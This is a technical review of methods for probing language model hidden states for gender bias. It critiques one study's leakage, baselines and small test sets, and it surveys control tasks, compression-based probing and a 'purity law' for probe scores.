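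The main text instead says that the hidden states come from "tokens in the reasoning chain". That cannot be right for the prompts without chain-of-thought, because they have no reasoning chain. The appendix's description fits both kinds of prompt and is probably accurate.

A probe applied to the reasoning tokens has to predict a choice the model has not yet written down. At the answer token, the text already contains all three options and the number of the chosen one, which together determine the label. High fidelity there might therefore only mean that the model has matched the number to its option.

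### A loss without a label

The appendix also prints a loss that could not have trained these probes by itself. Writing $p_S$, $p_A$ and $p_U$ for the probabilities that the probe gives to the stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and "unknown" answers, it is:

$$L = (p_S + p_A + p_U - 1)^2 + \min(1-p_S,\; 1-p_A,\; 1-p_U)^2$$

The first term pushes the three probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them close to 1. Neither term depends on the label. A probe that gives "unknown" a probability of 1 on every question has a loss of zero, and so does one that always predicts a stereotypical answer.

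Pearman and colleagues took this approach from Huang and Kwon's *Does It Know?* (2023), which sorts statements into true, false and uncertain. *Does It Know?* extends a method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which deliberately uses no labels. Burns and colleagues wrote every question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and trained the probe to give the two versions probabilities that added up to 1, with one close to zero. They also subtracted the average "Yes" hidden state from the hidden state of every "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply read the answer word.

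The method can work without labels because truth fits this pattern and few other features do. It does not determine which of the probe's two outputs means "Yes", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. Their probes averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels.

If Pearman and colleagues had followed this method, they would have needed three versions of every question, one with each answer. The probe would then have estimated which answer the model treats as true, which may not be the one it gave. Their appendix instead describes one hidden state per question, and the weights on rare answer types require labels. Some of the probes also matched the model's answer on every test question, which would be surprising without labels. Most likely they trained with an ordinary labelled loss and the printed formula is incomplete.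 In that case the results measure what they are described as measuring, but nobody could reproduce them from the formula.

### Fidelity by layer

Fidelity was high for most probes. The table gives the results on StereoSet, with each model's layers in order of depth:

| Model | Layer | Stereotype attention | Without chain-of-thought | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | high | 0.93 | 0.62 |
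| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | random choice | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | high | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | low | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10 | low | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13 | random choice | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25 | high | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36 | high | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| QwQ | 10 | low | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| QwQ | 13 | random choice | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| QwQ | 25 | high | 0.85 | 0.78 |
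| QwQ | 36 | high | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | random choice | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | high | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | high | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 27 | low | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Llama3-8B is missing because the paper gives identical figures for all four layers, which looks like a copying error. On BBQ without chain-of-thought, the model's fidelity was 0.85 at layer 5 and at least 0.99 at layers 13, 28 and 29.

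Pearman and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unrelated to stereotype attention. The table supports this in that neither high- nor low-attention layers do consistently better across models. In Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, the low-attention layer is the deepest of the four and has the highest or nearly the highest fidelity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the low-attention layer is the earliest and has lower fidelity than the two high-attention layers. Depth explains both cases better than attention does, but four layers per model are too few to separate the two effects reliably.

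The researchers excluded Qwen2.5-32B's results on BBQ and SocioEconomicQA, despite near-perfect fidelity. Without chain-of-thought, the model gave a biased answer to only about four of the 2,836 ambiguous BBQ questions, so a probe could reach near-perfect fidelity by always predicting "unknown". Several of these probes had a macro-F1 of 0.499, the score that strategy would produce.

Their table has an exception to their claim that low fidelity occurred only in the earliest layers. They also tested QwQ on BBQ's disambiguated questions, where the probe's fidelity with chain-of-thought was only 0.50 at layer 25 and 0.56 at layer 36. QwQ abstained on 3.5 per cent of these questions, so the probe's main task was to tell stereotypical answers from anti-stereotypical ones. The fidelity and average recall at layer 36 are consistent with a probe that recognised every abstention and was right about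 55 per cent of the time on the other answers.

Without chain-of-thought, the same calculation gives about 52 per cent at layer 25 and 92 per cent at layer 36. The information that separates the two kinds of answer therefore seems to become readable between these layers, but only when the model answers directly. In other cases, high fidelity may come largely from the easier task of telling abstentions from answers.

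### With and without chain-of-thought

The effect of chain-of-thought on fidelity varied between models. These counts leave out the results that Pearman and colleagues excluded, the disambiguated questions and Llama3-8B's suspect figures:

| Model | Probes whose fidelity rose | Probes whose fidelity fell |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 12 |
| QwQ | 1 | 15 |
| Llama3-8B | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6 | 1 |
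| Mistral-7B | 10 | 6 |

Pearman and colleagues suggest that reasoning may weaken or change the representation of bias in Qwen2.5-7B and QwQ. For QwQ, the changes are at least in a consistent direction. But many of the changes are small, and the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test sets have only about 40 questions each, so one question changes fidelity by about 2.5 points.

Chain-of-thought also changes the model's answers, and therefore the probe's labels. On the CrowS-Pairs test questions, Mistral abstained 63 per cent of the time without it and 81 per cent with it. Predicting "unknown" was therefore correct more often, and fidelity rose at all four layers. Fidelity can rise this way even if the model's representation of gender stays the same. As with attention scores, the remedy is to use only questions that the model answered the same way in both conditions.

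### How many bits it takes to describe gender

Fidelity and accuracy measure how well a trained probe performs, but not how hard the pattern was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes both. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states make the labels predictable, she needs far fewer bits.

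In the simplest version, Alice sends a small block of labels uncompressed, using one bit per label when there are two equally likely labels. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, and they both retrain on everything sent so far before repeating the process. Encoding a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave that label, so confident mistakes take more bits than confident correct predictions.

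Here are two invented probes that are equally good by the end, each with 100 labels to send. For simplicity, each gives the same probability to the right label throughout a block:

| Labels | Fast learner: probability | Bits | Slow learner: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 41–100 | 0.95 | 4.4 | 0.95 | 4.4 |
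| Total | | about 26 | | about 39 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 100 bits, so the compression is 3.8 (100/26) for the fast learner and 2.6 for the slow one.

Voita and Titov showed that a probe's accuracy can be misleading by comparing real parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with tags assigned to words at random. At the lowest layer of an older language model, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent). But describing the random tags took 302,000 bits, against 173,000 for the real ones, because the probe had to memorise them word by word.

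Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, applied the measure to gender. They tested several encoders, the family of models that includes BERT, on 396,347 short biographies labelled by the gender of the person described. For comparison, they repeated each measurement on a copy of the model with random weights.

In BERT-large, gender was easy to extract at the first layer and became harder to extract in later ones. At some point, usually near the end, it was harder to extract than from the copy with random weights. It then became easier again, and in every model compression was highest at the last layer. It reached 23.08 in BERT-large, which means that encoding a biography's gender takes about 1/23 of a bit. (The paper's formula inverts the compression ratio, but its values make sense only if higher compression means fewer bits.)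 A random network can do fairly well on this test because a word such as "she" leaves a trace in the hidden states even when the weights are untrained.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar call a model biased at a layer if gender is much easier to extract there than from the random copy. In this report's terms, that is gender information, not bias. Biographies usually refer to their subject as "he" or "she", and the paper doesn't mention removing these words, so a model may represent the person's gender simply because the text indicates it.

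In the paper's results, bias benchmark scores and compression can diverge. Further training with more dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network as it learns, improved BERT-base's scores on all three bias benchmarks, but its compression at the last layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63. Training BERT-large from the start on text with the gender words swapped cut its compression to 11.98, but adding the swapped text only after the original training left it at 20.34.

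### Phrasing and names

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, used two labels on the same prompts. They had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style was more direct, and the other had more of the features linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". They then added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name, and trained linear probes on 2,068 prompts at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B.

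The probes were most accurate at layer 5, where they identified the phrasing with an accuracy of 0.988 but the gender of the name with only 0.717. The phrasing also affected the outputs more than the name did. Women-associated phrasing led to plainer and less formal text, while the gender of the name had virtually no effect.

The two tasks are not equally hard, so these results don't show that the model represents phrasing more strongly than explicit gender. The rewriting changed words throughout the prompt, while a name is only a token or two near the end. Van Koevering and Field say they averaged the hidden states over all tokens, which would dilute the name much more than the phrasing. A probe trained on the hidden states at the name might do far better.

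There is also some doubt about which tokens the probes used. Both probes scored about 0.50 at layer 0, where each token's vector represents only the token itself. An average of those vectors should reveal whether a prompt contains "maybe" and "we", so the phrasing probe should have done much better than chance. A single token that is the same in every prompt, such as the last one in the chat format, would give a score of 0.50. If the probes used such a token, the low score for names would reflect how much information about the name had reached that token, and the model might still represent the gender clearly elsewhere.

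The phrasing label marks a style of writing, not the writer's gender. A woman who writes directly would fall into the men-associated group, and a probe can detect hedging without linking it to women. The probe might also have learned to detect GPT-4's rewriting, since human raters scored the women-associated versions as less realistic than the direct ones (3.35 against 4.33 out of 5).

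## How a probe can score highly without finding bias

A probe that recognised GPT-4's rewriting would score as well on new prompts as one that recognised the phrasing. Probes for gender bias face several problems of this kind. Each problem has a remedy, but some standard remedies fail on multiple-choice bias questions.

### Hidden states that contain the answer

Pearman and colleagues warn that "possible data leakage in our probing methodology could inflate metrics", but they don't say what kind. The obvious candidate is the token they probed, which is the number of the option the model had already picked.

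The digit alone doesn't reveal the answer type, because the options are in random order and "0" is the stereotypical one only about a third of the time. But some heads may also copy the content of the chosen option to that token. If the content is "Not enough information", the probe only has to detect a phrase of that sort, which would be just as easy for a question unrelated to gender. To separate stereotypical from anti-stereotypical answers, the probe needs to associate "dominant" with the stereotype of a man, using either a stereotype association in the model or similar questions in its own training data.

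Moving back one token does not help. The model computes its choice from the hidden state at "Answer:", so the choice must be there by the final layer, and it can be present at even earlier tokens. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B science questions with four lettered options and trained linear probes to identify the winning option. The probes could identify it in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the prompt asked for an answer. Wong and colleagues then reassigned the letters without moving the options. The probes could still find the winning option's position at the line break, but not its new letter. In late layers near the answer, they could find the letter but no longer the position. The models seem to choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards, whatever the question is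 about.

Only hidden states from before the options are free of this leakage. In BBQ and SocioEconomicQA the question comes first, so a researcher could train a probe on the hidden state at the end of "Who consistently misses bill payments?" to try to predict the answer. This would not work for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs in the format that Pearman and colleagues used, because every question opens with "Which of these is more accurate?" and the hidden states before the options are therefore identical. The researcher would have to rewrite the questions, for example as "What is my new male coworker like?"

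One control that works in any format is to run the same probe on non-social questions. The labels must mark a property that the probe can learn on some questions and apply to others, so arbitrary labels, which are enough for attention scores, would not work. For example, the options might be "The hammer is in the box", "The feather is in the box" and "Not enough information", with a label for whether the model picks the heavier object. If a probe reaches a fidelity of 0.90 on such questions and 0.92 on StereoSet, with a similar mix of answers, most of the 0.92 reflects how easy it is to tell which option a model chose.

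The neutral probe would probably do well. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on the science questions to recognise winning options one at a time. In the middle and late layers of both models, that probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on simple questions about colours.

### Questions that nearly all get the same answer

Qwen2.5-32B almost always abstained on BBQ. The test set has about 425 questions, and the reported figures imply that the model gave a biased answer to only one. A probe that ignores its input and always predicts "unknown" is therefore right 424 times out of 425, a fidelity of 0.998. The score for always guessing the most common label is called the majority-class baseline.

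Macro-F1 exposes the strategy. For "unknown", the probe's precision is 0.998 and its recall is 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.998 \times 1}{0.998 + 1} = 0.999$$

The F1 for the biased answer is zero because the probe never predicts it. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.499, exactly what several of the probes scored. But macro-F1 is fragile here too, because the whole range of scores depends on one or two questions. Two other probes on the same dataset scored 1.000 because they classified the single biased answer correctly. A third scored 0.833, which is consistent with classifying that answer correctly but also mistaking one abstention for a biased answer.

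The same baseline puts the other fidelities in perspective. These are the figures for StereoSet:

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Always predicting "unknown" | Lowest fidelity of four layers | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| QwQ | no | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
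| QwQ | yes | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | no | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | yes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Five of these 32 probes did worse than the baseline of always predicting "unknown". Most did better, but probes with the same fidelity can improve on their baselines by different amounts. Without chain-of-thought, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B at layer 16 and QwQ at layer 36 both had a fidelity of 0.90. The Qwen2.5-7B probe closed half of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, and the QwQ probe closed almost three quarters of its gap.

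A probe can find biased answers even when its fidelity is below the baseline. On BBQ, the probe at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B had a fidelity of 0.918 against a baseline of 0.984. However, it found an average of 81% of each of the three answer types (an average recall of 0.81), while always guessing the same type would score 0.33. Pearman and colleagues gave rare answer types more weight in training, so the probe found most of the biased answers but also raised many false alarms. A fair report would give the baseline, the average recall and the number of test questions of each type. This test had only about seven biased answers, so even the average recall is a rough estimate.

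### Test sets of 40 questions

On StereoSet's 40 or so test questions, a fidelity of 0.925 means 37 correct predictions, and another 40 questions of the same kind could easily have given a different number. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true fidelities that are compatible with such a result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

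Here $\hat p$ is the observed fidelity, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 37 out of 40, the interval runs from 0.80 to 0.97. (The simpler textbook formula gives an upper limit above 1.) The baseline was 0.80, so the result only just rules out a probe that is no better than constant guessing.

Comparisons between conditions are even less certain, because both scores have sampling error. At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-32B, fidelity rose from 0.63 without chain-of-thought to 0.80 with it, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.36. If the two test sets are treated as independent samples, only two of the 16 changes on StereoSet have intervals that exclude zero. Both are falls in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.93 to 0.62 at layer 8 and from 1.00 to 0.85 at layer 20. One such result in 16 could easily occur by chance, but the fall at layer 8 is too large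 to dismiss that way. Testing the probes on the same questions in both conditions would allow a more sensitive comparison. The printed fractions suggest that this was not done for Qwen2.5-7B, because they are consistent with 40 test questions in one condition and 39 in the other.

The larger datasets allow firmer conclusions. On SocioEconomicQA, which has more than 300 test questions, the answer types seem to have become harder for QwQ's layer 13 probe to separate with chain-of-thought. The probe's average recall, which does not depend directly on how common each answer type is, fell from 0.80 to 0.58. Its fidelity fell from 0.93 to 0.76, far more than chance would explain, but the baseline fell by almost the same amount, from 0.85 to 0.68, because QwQ abstained less.

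A researcher with little data can split it into training and test sets several times and average the results. This uses the data more fully but adds no new evidence, because every split uses the same questions. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, a statistical test that treated five such splits as independent found a "signal" in pure noise in 22 to 37 per cent of cases, although its nominal error rate was 5 per cent.

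### Memorised words

A probe trained on occupation labels can memorise that "nurse" has the label "female", even if the model makes no link between nurses and women.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can predict such tags only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

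| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real tags, but the results on random tags show that the large probes could have achieved their scores mostly by memorising.

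A version for gender could use the 40 WinoBias occupations. The researcher trains one probe on the labels from the list and another on labels from a coin toss:

| Occupation | Label from the list | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | female | male |
| secretary | female | female |
| carpenter | male | female |
| physician | male | male |

Control labels are assigned to occupations by coin toss, and every sentence about a nurse gets the same one, so a probe can score well on them by memorising occupations. Selectivity is the score on the gender labels minus the score on the control labels. If the probes score 0.97 on the gender labels and 0.94 on the control labels, selectivity is 0.03, and the 0.97 is no evidence that the model links nurses with women. If the control probe scores 0.60, selectivity is 0.37 and memorisation explains much less of the 0.97.

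The control task has to assign each occupation one random label and use it in every sentence about that occupation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If a separate coin toss set each sentence's label, no probe could predict the labels of new sentences, so control accuracy would always be about 0.50 and every probe would look selective.

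Control tasks are also less informative for short lists. Hewitt and Liang's probes had to memorise tags for a whole vocabulary, but a list of 40 occupations needs only 40 labels. A hidden state has thousands of entries, and a linear probe with that many weights can usually fit any labelling of 40 distinct points. Selectivity would then be close to zero even if the model had strong stereotypes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, that success on random tags may not come only from the probe. Any probe can memorise tags more easily when the model represents each word's identity very clearly. The paper's own method, which learns a prompt instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74 per cent on random part-of-speech tags. It had the lowest selectivity of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests indicated that it learned the least by itself.

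This also affects comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. The same effect might explain why gender was sometimes easier to extract from Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's untrained models than from trained ones.

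### Keeping each occupation or template on one side

For a short list of occupations, a better remedy is to put all the sentences about each occupation in either the training set or the test set. A probe trained without "nurse" can succeed on it only if the hidden states for "nurse" resemble those for other occupations with the same label.

The sample size is then the number of occupations, not the number of sentences. If a probe labels 8 of 10 unseen occupations correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 0.49 to 0.94, even if each occupation appears in a hundred sentences. Rotating the test set so that each of the 40 occupations is tested once gives 40 results, and 32 correct would narrow the interval to between 0.65 and 0.90.

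The probes in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* predicted the stereotype attached to 16 occupations with an AUC of 1.000, but they could have done so by memorising the 16 words. For the train-test split, the paper describes grouping sentences by the combination of occupation and template, so "nurse" in one template could be in the training set while "nurse" in another was in the test set.

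Templates cause the same problem for probes that predict a model's answers. BBQ and SocioEconomicQA generate many questions from each template. If a model gives stereotypical answers to most versions of a question about bills, a probe can recognise the template and predict the usual answer. Pearman and colleagues do not mention keeping questions from the same template together when they divided the dataset, so this could be part of the leakage they warn about.

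A bad split can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used matched pairs of texts with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy was 0.244, well below chance, because each test text closely resembled a training text with the opposite label. Keeping the pairs together raised accuracy to 0.56. The same can happen with minimal pairs about gender.

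In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, random splits raised the AUC for predicting a text's gender only slightly, by at most 0.011. The dataset combined every context with both genders, so a probe could not infer the label by recognising the context. Random splits could still inflate the scores of probes that predict answer types, because a model may give some types of answer more often for certain templates.

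A control task can test for this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem, because success was more common at some positions in a chain of reasoning than at others. It therefore shuffled the labels among hidden states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B. For bias questions, the researcher would shuffle the model's answer types among questions from the same template. A probe that detects only the template will do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

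It also helps to check whether the text alone predicts a probe's labels. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a classifier that saw only which words were in each prompt predicted a probe's labels with an AUC of 0.993, so even a near-perfect probe would have been weak evidence that the model represented anything beyond those words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predicted which capabilities a request calls for, and added 220 requests with misleading words to make the comparison with a word-based classifier more demanding. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on ordinary requests to 60 per cent on the misleading ones, while the word-based classifier's fell from 83 to 39 per cent. The probe was detecting more than individual words, but the drop suggests that it had relied on them too.

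### How powerful the probe should be

A more powerful probe can find patterns that a linear one misses, but it can also memorise more. Hewitt and Liang found that shrinking the hidden layer and penalising large weights (weight decay) helped limit this, as did training on fewer examples when the task was predicting parts of speech. Dropout, the most popular precaution at the time, did not reliably help. Linear probes were the most selective overall, but more powerful probes were more accurate on the harder task of predicting which word in a sentence depends on which.

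Pearman and colleagues trained each of their two-layer probes on only about 180 StereoSet questions. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, so even a linear probe has far more weights than training examples. There is also little sign that extra layers help with so few examples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* compared probes in 72 settings with 300 texts each, covering gender, race, religion and age. The typical AUC of a small neural network was 0.015 lower than that of a linear probe, and the network did noticeably better in only four settings.

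Recent work therefore still uses powerful probes, but with safeguards. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) accepts results from a two-layer probe with 1,024 hidden units only if they pass a selectivity threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists leaving out all examples of a word as a standard control, but relies mainly on a harder test. The test pairs sentences that have the same morally loaded verb but differ in whether the act was wrong. On sentence types absent from training, the paper's probe scored 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a classifier based on words alone.

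For gender bias, it makes sense to start with a linear probe and test it on unseen occupations and templates. A two-layer probe is worth reporting if it does better on the same test.

### Gender mixed up with topic, dialect and job

In natural text, men and women tend to appear in different contexts. The biographies that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used cover 28 occupations. If 90 per cent of the nurses were women and 90 per cent of the surgeons were men, a probe could predict the gender of these people with 90 per cent accuracy just by recognising their job. A probe may also predict gender from dialect, such as a region's spelling, if most of the texts about women come from that region.

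Removing names and pronouns does not remove every cue to gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) anonymised German résumés written by language models and made their wording gender-neutral. The intended gender could still be predicted with an accuracy of 0.88 for Gemini's résumés, 0.83 for ChatGPT's and 0.67 for a smaller Qwen model's. Words that indicated gender in Qwen's résumés included "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (goal-oriented). A probe on the hidden states for these texts could therefore score well by detecting mentions of sport, without finding gender bias in the model.

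*Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) probes the same stories twice, with and without the main character's name and direct gender words. The fall in AUC shows how much the probe relied on these explicit cues. The probe's remaining performance could still come from the character's job or the plot.

Probes that depend on such correlations tend to fail on other data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict how well language learners write. The probes worked on essays like those in training but lost accuracy on other collections, apparently because they had learned the essays' topics and languages. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* deliberately created a similar problem by making one gender more common in sentences about professions and the other in sentences about traits. On balanced test data, the AUC for gender fell from 0.699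 to 0.615, although each figure comes from a single random sample.

Researchers can remedy this by matching items on features other than the one being probed. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades questions from hospital patients, pairs each question with a higher-grade one on the same topic, so a probe cannot succeed by distinguishing topics such as liver metastases and parking. It also keeps all questions on a topic in the same data split. For biographies, researchers could choose equal numbers of women and men within each occupation and dialect, then test the probe on occupations absent from training.

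Matched pairs that differ only in the gender word remove topic, dialect and job completely, but a probe can then succeed by recognising the gender word. To look for a stereotype association, the researcher can vary the trait as well:

| | dominant | submissive |
|---|---|---|
| My new male coworker is … | stereotypical | anti-stereotypical |
| My new female coworker is … | anti-stereotypical | stereotypical |

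Each gender word and each trait appears equally often under both labels, so a linear classifier given only the words can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 per cent. A linear probe can get all four right only if the hidden state already represents the combination of gender and trait. A two-layer probe could compute the combination from separate information about the gender and the trait. But it could succeed on traits missing from its training data only if the model represents something that "dominant" shares with other stereotypically male traits.

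## What a probe score means when few texts mention gender

Most ordinary texts don't mention gender, and a probe's score falls as such texts become more common, even if the model stays the same. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* by Mo Hai and Haifeng Li opens with the example of an auditor who trains a linear probe to tell texts about women from texts about men. The probe's AUC is 1.0 on minimal pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but 0.70 on a more realistic collection where about seven sentences in ten have no gender cue. On a sample of a hundred sentences with even fewer cues, it is 0.55, which guessing could easily produce.

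AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher "woman" score to a random text labelled "woman" than to a random text labelled "man". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0. The auditor could conclude that the model contains a lot of gender information, some, or none, depending on which of the three numbers she looked at.

### Purity and separation

Hai and Li explain the three scores with two quantities. Purity (α) is the share of texts that contain a gender cue. Separation (*s*) is the distance between the average hidden states of texts that mention a woman and texts that mention a man, in units of the spread within each group. The two groups overlap heavily at a separation of 1 and barely overlap at 4.

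The theory assumes that texts without a cue fall midway between the two groups, and that their labels are no better than coin tosses. The best possible AUC then follows from drawing one text with each label and asking how many of the two have a cue:

| Texts with a cue | How often this happens | Chance of ranking the two correctly |
|---|---|---|
| both | $\alpha^2$ | $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$ |
| one | $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ | $\Phi(s/2\sqrt{2})$ |
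| neither | $(1-\alpha)^2$ | 1/2 |

$\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives what Hai and Li call the purity law:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

When the separation is large, both values of $\Phi$ are almost 1, and the probe goes wrong only when neither text has a cue. The law then simplifies to

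$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} \approx \frac12 + \frac{\alpha(2-\alpha)}{2}$$

At a purity of 0.3, neither text in a pair has a cue 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The probe has to guess on those pairs and gets half of them wrong, so its AUC is at most 0.755.

To test this, Hai and Li combined their minimal pairs with neutral versions of the same sentences, in which "person" or "individual" replaces the gender word. They gave the neutral sentences random labels. Each mixed dataset had 300 sentences, 90 with a gender word and 210 without. These are the results for gender:

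| Model | Parameters | AUC, minimal pairs | Estimated separation | AUC, purity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.000 | 10.39 | 0.699 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 1.000 | 14.15 | 0.702 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 1.000 | 16.43 | 0.691 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 1.000 | 18.68 | 0.715 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 1.000 | 13.27 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 1.000 | 8.27 | 0.686 |

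Most of these models are old and small. BERT dates from 2018 and the GPT-2 family from 2019. Only the Qwen model resembles the models in other recent work on bias.

The mixed scores are 0.04 to 0.08 below the predicted maximum. That is reasonable, because the law describes the best possible probe and these probes were trained on only a few hundred sentences. Across nine levels of purity, the prediction's average error for gender was between 0.018 and 0.048, and was largest for BERT.

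The agreement is a weaker test of the theory than it appears. Above a separation of about 6.6, the law gives nearly the same curve for any separation, so the results cannot confirm the estimates in the table. The researchers also labelled 70 per cent of the sentences by coin toss, which no probe can predict, so much of the predicted fall follows from how they built the dataset. The experiment does show that an AUC can drop from 1.0 to 0.70 without any change in the model.

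### Why minimal pairs cannot rank models

Every text in a minimal pair has a cue, so purity is 1 and the law reduces to $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, which is already 0.998 at a separation of 4. GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B both score 1.000, although their estimated separations are 18.68 and 8.27. The same happened for race, religion and age, with estimated separations as high as 40.

Hai and Li recommend ranking models by separation instead, or by AUC on mixed text with the same purity and sample size. Neither works well for their own gender results. The AUCs on mixed text span only 0.044, and the sampling error of an AUC near 0.7 on 300 texts is about 0.03. The separations differ more, but when they fitted the separation to each model's whole curve, GPT-2 Small came out slightly above GPT-2 XL (4.41 against 4.06), the reverse of the order in the table. A larger separation also isn't evidence of bias, because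 it means that a model distinguishes "man" from "woman" more sharply.

Probes also reach perfect scores only with words as explicit as these. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, trained classifiers to predict the usual gender of 470 first names from the names' hidden states in four models. Some of the names were ambiguous, and accuracy was only 66 to 77 per cent. Van Koevering and Field's probe for the name at the end of a prompt had a similar accuracy. The purity law doesn't cover such partial cues because it treats every text as having a full cue or none. Hai and Li leave graded cues to future work.

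*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) used Dutch sentences that state a person's gender, such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"), and measured gender by projection, without fitting a probe to minimal pairs. BERT's hidden states often didn't reflect the stated gender on this measure when it went against the stereotype of the job. A perfect probe score shows that the gender word has left a trace somewhere in the hidden states, but the job could still outweigh that word on another measure.

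### How many texts an audit needs

If the hidden states contain no information about the labels, the AUC on held-out texts still varies around 0.5 by chance. With *n* texts, half with each label, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{3n^2}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{3n}}$$

For 300 texts, the standard deviation of a chance-level probe's score is 0.033. To pass a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a probe must score 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5, or about 0.555. Under the simplified purity law, the best possible probe averages 0.555 when α(2−α)/2 is 0.055. This corresponds to a purity α of about 0.056, or 17 texts with a gender cue out of 300.

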